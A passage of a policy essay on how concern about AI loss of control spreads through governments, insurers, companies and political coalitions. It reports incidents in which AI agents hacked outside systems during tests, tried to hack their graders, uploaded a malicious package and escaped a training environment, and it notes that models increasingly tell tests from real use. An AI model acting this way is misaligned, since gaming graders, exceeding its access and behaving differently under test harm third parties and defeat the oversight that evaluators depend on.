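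The framework appeared six months after the Beijing meeting and lists some of the same dangers. The dialogues may have influenced it, or both groups may have read the same research. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been available in Chinese since 2015. But a million dollars is unlikely to have bought the agreement of a government that distrusts foreign foundations and wants to lead the world in AI. China is strong evidence that a state with no attachment to effective altruism can take loss of control seriously, though Chinese officials may not have arrived at the idea by themselves.

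By late 2026 the phrase "loss of control" was common in the news. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), which relayed a state television report on the expected European investigations, said that the break-ins had raised fears of AI "loss of control". Chinese state media also have an obvious motive to publicize the failures of American companies.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley also led to a regular review of the science, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it, with advice from a panel representing the summit countries and other partners. The AI Safety Institute supplied the secretariat and modelled the review on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio's team reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them, but doesn't recommend policies.

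Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of the panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The report, published in January 2025, described disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, published in February 2026, added that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes a good result on a safety test less reassuring.

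A government did not endorse the findings by nominating a panel member. Bengio and the writers had the final say over this review, whereas the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries line by line. The nominations still gave countries with no ties to effective altruism a chance to object, and the writers recorded disagreement where they found it. Officials who distrust effective altruism can use this review without relying on the movement's forums or forecasts.

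### Governments that copy one another

The United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries set up AI safety institutes after Britain did. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* notes that some built new bodies, while the EU and Singapore gave the job to existing ones. If governments acted because Britain had, the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration did not make 28 independent judgments. By the formula for correlated opinions, if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their judgments would be worth about two independent ones (28/14.5). Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in the 1880s whether societies that shared a custom had invented it separately or borrowed it from one another.

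The 0.5 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Historians could narrow it down by checking when each phrase entered a government's drafts and whom the drafters had been meeting. That is feasible for Britain and the EU, which release many of their papers, though often after a long delay. It is close to impossible for China, where we would learn the most from the answer.

It is also hard to tell whether these governments are acting out of concern for safety. Sunak wanted investment, the Chinese Communist Party wants control of information, and European officials have long wanted more power over American technology companies. Each could have adopted the language of safety for those reasons alone. Spending public money or confronting a large company is better evidence of concern than signing a declaration, and a government's decision to hold back its own country's best model would be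 better evidence still. The Commission's questioning of two companies is weaker evidence than that, because both are American.

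## What makes companies and insurers act on safety

Companies, like governments, can act on safety for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. An AI system that misbehaves can cost its owner money through lawsuits, gaps in insurance, lost customers, nervous investors, security breaches and fines. Some of these pressures already change what companies do, while others mostly have little practical effect.

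### Lawsuits

In many countries, a company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care has to pay for it. American lawyers often explain "reasonable" with a formula from Learned Hand, a judge who decided a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

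In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that deleted a customer's records.

Lawsuits probably influence products too. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after using ChatGPT sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month, though bad publicity may have mattered as much as the suit. Semafor reports that a California judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion payment from Anthropic to authors in a copyright case. Although that case wasn't about safety, the sum is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of California's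 SB 53.

### Insurance

Insurance could make firms pay every year for the remote risk of a lawsuit. If insurers charged careful firms less, every firm would have a reason to be careful now. But many liability insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies.

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove cover for harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Of the other two, one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes only injury or damage from a firm's products and finished work. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. *Why your clients probably aren't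 covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked for them. The exclusions give firms no new reason to be careful if they don't know they have lost cover.

Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell specialized policies that pay out when an AI model performs badly or makes things up, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But the largest AI companies can't buy enough cover. Semafor puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million, though people familiar with the cover dispute that figure. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. Insurers lack reliable data on past incidents, so they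 can't tell what a large AI loss is likely to cost.

### Customers, investors and regulators

Large companies already make software suppliers fill in security questionnaires and show independent audits, and they can ask for the same assurance about AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, has existed since 2023. Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025, presumably in part because buyers value the certification.

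But buyers' purchasing power promotes safety only if they want safety. In the best-known purchasing decision of 2026, the Pentagon turned away from Anthropic because the company insisted on limits to military use. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

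Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which could make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

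Risk disclosures in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they look. Shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out but rarely over one it exaggerated, so lawyers tend to include everything. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for telling the public little about the risks they face. Disclosure law has the same limitation, because it exists to protect investors.

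Regulators can impose larger costs. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion for breaking the AI Act. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, partly because signing made it easier to show they were complying with the law, but Meta refused. American companies also have to worry about sudden government orders. After the export controls of June 2026, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that there was definitely regulatory risk.

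### What a safeguard is worth to one firm

Suppose a retailer wants to let an AI agent work in its customer database. It could buy a safeguard that limits what the agent can reach, records everything it does and asks a person to approve risky actions. The example uses these assumptions:

- A serious breach costs the firm $5 million, the record average for a data breach that Claims Journal reported in July 2026.
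- The yearly chance that the agent causes one is 4% without the safeguard and 1% with it. Both figures are invented.
- The safeguard costs $90,000 a year, also an invented figure.

Expected loss without the safeguard = 0.04 × $5 million = $200,000

Expected loss with it = 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

The safeguard saves $150,000 a year in expected losses and costs $90,000, a net saving of $60,000. Skipping it would be negligent under Hand's formula. The firm doesn't need exact probabilities, because the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by more than 1.8 percentage points.

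Insurance can remove the financial reason to buy the safeguard. If a policy pays 80% of any loss and the premium is the same for everyone, the firm keeps only 20% of the saving, or $30,000, which is less than the safeguard's $90,000 cost. The firm would buy the safeguard if the insurer checked for it and took the other $120,000 off the premium. It would also buy it if the insurer refused to cover AI at all, because the firm would then bear the whole loss.

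Insurers can reward care with lower premiums only if they can check what their customers do. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives cyber insurance as a discouraging precedent. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still lacks the means of verification that would let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one for aviation, so that insurers have data to work from.

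### When the harm is larger than the firm

The same sum fails for a catastrophe such as the internet takeover that Amodei warned of in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Suppose the damage is $300 billion and a safeguard costing $200 million a year lowers the yearly chance of it from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A firm can't pay out more than it owns, so:

value of the safeguard to the firm = reduction in probability × the smaller of (damages it must pay, its assets)

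| Who is deciding | Most they can lose | Value of the safeguard per year | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| A developer with $131 billion | $131 billion | $131 million | No |
| Everybody who would suffer the damage | $300 billion | $300 million | Yes |

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even one of the richest AI companies would turn down a safeguard that is clearly worth buying for society as a whole. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

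Even a developer rich enough to pay for all the damage would have too little financial reason to prevent it if most of it fell on strangers who could never collect. Victims of a swarm might be unable to prove whose agents had attacked them, courts often refuse claims for purely economic loss, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. If the developer had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, or $30 billion, the safeguard would be worth $30 million to it.

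Insurers can't fill the gap. Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI's $300 million of cover, if it has that much, would pay for a thousandth of the damage in the example. Amodei accepts that liability isn't enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting to add regulation to existing liability law without weakening it.

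### The break-ins of 2026

The break-ins during tests in 2026 were small enough for ordinary commercial pressures to matter. In the best-known case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued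 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as CNN reported. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its model had entered real systems. Meta and Google deserve credit for making such incidents public, though they couldn't count on the hacked companies to keep them secret.

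Cyber insurers responded within weeks to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although these had caused no reported damage. Claims Journal reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. Most cyber policies are written for attacks by an intruder. If a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent then exposes private data, there may be no hacker and no unauthorized access, so it is unclear whether the policy would pay.

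These insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not adding exclusions. QBE said it still covers ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. But some in the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once. So insurers are adapting to small incidents and considering whether to stop covering large ones, where charging careless companies more would do the most good. The lawyer who spoke to Jergler attributed the wider liability exclusions to the rapid spread of AI in general, so they are not clearly a response to the break-ins.

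The effect on customers is harder to see. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it disclosed its incidents. But an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that a company short of computing power may have to limit use or delay new customers, which would also slow growth.

Rogue models had become a normal subject for investors by then. Morningstar's interviewer remarked that hardly a week went by without news of one, and asked the analyst what they meant for Anthropic's shareholders. Investors still bought the shares in November. They may have paid less than they would have without the break-ins, but the four disclosed incidents didn't prevent the company from selling shares on the stock market.

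AI companies made the most visible changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Proposals for a shared limit

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that this is needed to preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

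Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Over a passage of N words, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p over all N words) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, which is better because lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 for the weaker model and 2.1 for the stronger.

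Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is close to right as the proposal stands, because a company could endorse it and change nothing.

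Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarizes Kaplan's three objections.

Loss measures what a model gains from pretraining, but not what it gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on capability, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

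Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it is no less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

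Kaplan's objections are convincing. If Anthropic only wanted to appear restrained, a limit that was easy to cheat would have suited it better, and it would have had little reason to object. But a limit on pretraining would favor whichever company is best at reinforcement learning, so no company is a neutral judge of what a limit should measure.

### Concern, advantage or marketing

Executives could be asking for restraint because they are frightened, because limits would help them against competitors, or because caution is good publicity. They would write essays about human control in all three cases, so the essays are weak evidence of their motives.

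Companies reveal more through actions that cost them money. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as admitting that publishing its models' loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

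A six-week delay matters when leading companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei says. But he announced it less than two weeks after the company went public, and outsiders can't see the original schedule. One of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, and any company would want to protect its most valuable property.

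The prospectus also seems to conflict with the essay. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that self-improvement was its core business plan, that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement, and that it wouldn't slow down alone. The two positions are compatible if the company fears self-improvement but is more afraid of being the only one to stop. A company would also say both things if it expected no agreement to slow down.

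Competitive advantage explains companies' support for some rules better than others. Expensive licenses could keep small firms out, which is the usual accusation of regulatory capture. A limit on capability would restrict the leading company first and let the others catch up, so it would appeal more to a company afraid of falling behind. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

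Anthropic treats marketing and concern for safety as compatible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and sometimes customers, and rivals copy them to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in. Either way, the strategy works only if safety is good publicity, so the fact that Anthropic profits from its reputation doesn't show that its concern is fake.

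Some conduct would help to separate the motives.

| What a company could do | What it would be evidence against |
|---|---|
| Hold back a finished, profitable model for months while rivals release theirs | Marketing and competitive advantage |
| Accept a limit that it would reach before its rivals | Competitive advantage |
| Support a law with outside inspectors and penalties that it can't easily avoid | Marketing |
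| Keep an expensive precaution after the press has lost interest | Marketing |

Anthropic's October draft bill was weak, which counts against the company on the third of these tests. Its six-week delay is a small step towards meeting the first. OpenAI's September pause is also a step, though the company had just lost control of an agent and had its own reasons to stop.

Outsiders can judge such conduct only if they can see it. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei says it has since begun working with them. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, they could check and report whether the six-week delay happened and how the company used the time.

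## Proposals for winning wider support

Evaluators can report what a company does with its models, but only customers, voters or governments can make the company behave differently. Advocates of AI safety disagree about how to win their support, partly because every proposal would require the field to give up something it values.

### Joining people who are already angry

In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* proposed a mass coalition around jobs, children and the power of billionaires. It argued that politicians respond to organized groups, and that the people AI has already hurt will fight hardest. Their complaints resemble the fear of losing control of AI, because in both cases a few companies take risks with other people's lives and nobody can stop them. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, calls job losses, surveillance and data centers the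 symptoms, and unaccountable investors and executives the disease. Bannon and other Trump loyalists signed the group's letter in May.

John Sherman, a video producer who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would start with parents worried about their children and people worried about a data center in their neighborhood. The field would benefit from more supporters. In March, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people.

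Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such a coalition to drop extinction from its demands. He argues that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centers, are often poor policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could waste both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass legislation anyway, and that the people who take part will shape it.

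The defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state laws supports McCoy's view, because people with other motives won something that safety groups badly wanted. But these allies were blocking a bill, and they may still disagree about which laws to pass.

Anger is also hard to direct. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the remarks. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that political organizing gives frustrated people a better outlet. That is plausible, but the man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the server of PauseAI, a campaign group that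 condemned the attack, so contact with an organization was evidently not enough.

### Coalitions that already exist

Broad coalitions have formed since 2025, and the Future of Life Institute organized the two largest. It launched a statement against superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) lists the statement's signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000.

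The institute then held workshops with unions, churches and campaign groups, which met in New Orleans to ratify 33 principles. In March 2026, Hardin announced the result in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists about 40 organizations as endorsers.

The other two coalitions in the table are a group of British parliamentarians and the video makers behind Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. Stan (2026) describes the parliamentarians in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

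| Coalition | Some of those who joined | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; the papal adviser Paolo Benanti | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | AFL-CIO Tech Institute; American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; Congress of Christian Leaders; Institute for Family Studies; Progressive Democrats of America | The same condition, plus off-switches, labels on bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in some egregious cases |
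| Letter to Andy Burnham | More than 70 MPs and peers, including Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians and 15 former ministers | A British ban on superintelligence and an international agreement |
| Team Human | Creators with over 300 million subscribers, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt | A global slowdown through international agreements |

Many of these people make the same demand for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. A teachers' union can support the declaration out of concern for its members' jobs and pupils.

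Endorsing a list of 33 principles doesn't show which ones a group would fight for, though, because a list that long gives everybody something to like. The superintelligence clause is at least explicit. The wording on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would prohibit development until the same two conditions are met and rule out systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.

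On 15 September 2026 the institute brought many of these people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. Bernie Sanders and Bannon shared the stage (Democracy Now!, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Headline “Pro-Human Assembly” Calling for AI Regulations*, 2026). The planned speakers also included Jacob Coxon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the archbishop of San Francisco and Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers (Curi, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026).

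Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents it as a bill from leading progressives. It goes well beyond what Bannon and the evangelicals had signed:

- The statement would let the prohibition end once its two conditions were met. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no such conditions.
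- The bill covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already do.
- It would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.
- Individuals who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

The coalition spanned both parties, but its first big bill came from one wing of one party. A Republican who signed the statement could oppose the bill without contradicting themselves. Tying safety to a party risks losing such supporters, but the SAFE AI Act outline, which has a Republican co-author, shows that this can be avoided.

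The British letter has had little effect so far. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help, and the government said it didn't support this one. Burnham's later proposal for the G20 is limited to oversight and disclosure, much less than the signatories wanted. When world leaders at the United Nations called for coordination that month, the Future of Life Institute's president welcomed the call but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

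The concrete results concern children and schools. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The teachers' unions reached an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data from being used to train AI. Both are worthwhile, but neither restrains superintelligence. This is roughly what Leicht predicted, although a year is a short time to secure a treaty.

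Some allies may be harder to win over with concessions than he fears. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety. If other child-safety groups agree, it will be difficult to win support for pre-emption, even with generous exceptions for children.

### Leaders with no stake in the movement or the companies

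These coalitions have broad membership, but opponents already associate their organizer, the Future of Life Institute, with effective altruism. Vitalik Buterin, one of the donors on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's list, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Williams, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers in November, wants humanists to lead instead. If the campaign were run by people with nothing to gain from AI companies and no attachment to effective altruism, listeners would have one less reason to discount its message.

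Some insiders share the worry about the companies. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts from two years before its article. In it, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing group METR, compared the field to a world in which people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong.

The break has since become public. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety joined the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI yet racing "to build it first". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing the allies that helped to make it. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the Center for AI Safety, so a group can evidently accept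 the effective altruist movement's money and still attack the company closest to the movement.

However, hostility to one company is a weak basis for a movement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and a leading accelerationist who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos. An accelerationist and a safety group can both dislike Anthropic while wanting opposite laws.

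The main difficulty is that money and expertise are in the places Williams wants to move away from. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before leaving in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

The objection about expertise is only half right. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Many experts outside the companies are worried, but they lack access to the newest models, which only the companies or a government can give them.

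Money is harder to replace. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members. If each member gave a dollar a month to AI safety, that would raise $21.6 million a year, or about 5% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. This would pay for a good campaign but not for a research field, so independent leadership looks feasible for advocacy but much less so for research, unless governments pay.

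### Research that outsiders can check

Researchers who can't change their funders can still make their work easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes eight principles for this and a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. It also includes four levels of disclosure to cover work too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

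Navaie tried out a simpler checklist on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, which is to the field's credit. But only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share could be higher than zero. For no successes in n papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval he used is:

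1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 28%

Independent checks are probably uncommon, though they may be less rare than the pilot suggests. Navaie coded the papers alone. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show that alignment research is worse than other machine-learning research.

The public won't read any of this, but most people take medicines without reading the drug trials because they trust that somebody competent has read them. Navaie's proposal is meant for the officials, funders and reviewers who decide whether to rely on a safety claim, and it is a good one for them. It would do little to persuade critics who distrust the researchers' motives more than their methods.

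A laboratory that adopts strict standards alone also publishes more slowly and exposes flaws that its rivals can hide. Coefficient Giving could reduce this disadvantage by making independent verification a condition of its grants. Most of the independent field would have to comply because it depends on this one donor.

### Making safety sound ordinary

Another way to avoid the argument about effective altruism is to describe AI safety as a branch of engineering. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes this case through a satirical comparison to drone regulation. American officials regulated drones through a long and boring process in which aviation experts studied collisions with airliners. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the officials had instead paid new graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into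 people.

As the joke shows, the engineering frame can leave out risks that have no precedent. Aviation experts knew how drones fail because drones had already failed, but there is no record of machines taking over. Loi and colleagues would likewise have policy address accountability for AI, not AGI. A regulator who closely followed either approach could do excellent work on hiring software without ever testing whether a model resists shutdown.

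Engineering standards can also be stricter than they sound. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight-hours. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its hourly failure rate is below about 3/n. Proving the aviation standard by testing alone would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this by analyzing parts whose failure rates they know, but AI developers can't do the same. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* therefore uses the aviation standard only as an analogy, and adds that a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave well because it can tell it is being tested.

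Framing AI safety as a national security issue has attracted people whom an engineering framing would not. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the superintelligence statement, and the British parliamentarians called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The security framing can still include loss of control, which Britain's institute continued to address after it changed its name. But a government that fears a weapon often wants to have it first, and Trump's main argument against slowing down was also about national security.

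### Admitting the connection

Changing the vocabulary won't hide who pays for the research. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, and calls the trend dangerous. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for one of the movement's meetings, argues that effective altruists should openly embrace the task of making the transition to AGI go well. Neither is mainly about public relations, but both suggest keeping the effective altruist name.

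Carlsmith's farewell post is an example of openness. He told readers where he had worked, where he was going and why, and that communications staff at both employers had seen the post before he published it.

Opponents can use whatever effective altruists disclose. Wang based part of his allegation of a coordinated campaign on an old forum account and a conference talk. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) opens its attack from the left with Manifund's recent hiring of Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over her part in the FTX affair.

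But these details were already public, and concealing them gives critics something else to criticize. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains of newly rich Anthropic employees who are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group loses two points of approval if it admits a tie and five if a reporter exposes it. Hiding the tie is better only if the chance of exposure is below 40%, and few people who have posted under their own names for a decade can count on a chance that low.

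Openness about ties to effective altruism matters most in Washington and in the press, where people know the movement. A leaflet for the general public hardly needs to explain effective altruism, which 98% of its readers couldn't define. A line about funding on the group's website and a straight answer to anyone who asks would probably be enough.

### How the campaign against the bomb outgrew the physicists

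Concern about nuclear weapons also began with a small group of technical people. In 1945 scientists who had built the atomic bomb formed a federation to lobby for international control of it. They tried to frighten the public into supporting this. The historian Paul Boyer argues in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that this backfired, because frightened Americans could just as easily conclude that they needed more bombs than the Soviet Union.

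A mass movement formed a decade later, driven more by radioactive fallout than by arguments about the end of civilization. In 1954 an American nuclear test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Pacifists and liberals founded the campaign group SANE in 1957, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women went on strike for a day. In *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), Lawrence Wittner, the movement's leading historian, credits such pressure with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments, so it is hard to tell how much the protesters contributed.

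This history supports Sherman's idea of side roads, because parents who worried about contaminated milk helped win an arms control treaty. It supports Leicht equally well, because the treaty moved testing underground, where it no longer contaminated milk, and much of the public lost interest. The United States then carried out more tests than it had before the treaty.

SANE also faced the charge that outsiders controlled it. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd demanded that it purge Communists, and its leaders adopted a rule excluding them. SANE lost many active members, and the accusations continued. In 1982 President Reagan suggested that foreign agents had helped to stir up the movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons, yet voters in eight of nine states backed the freeze that year. But David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians who adopted the freeze removed most of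 its content. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported it.

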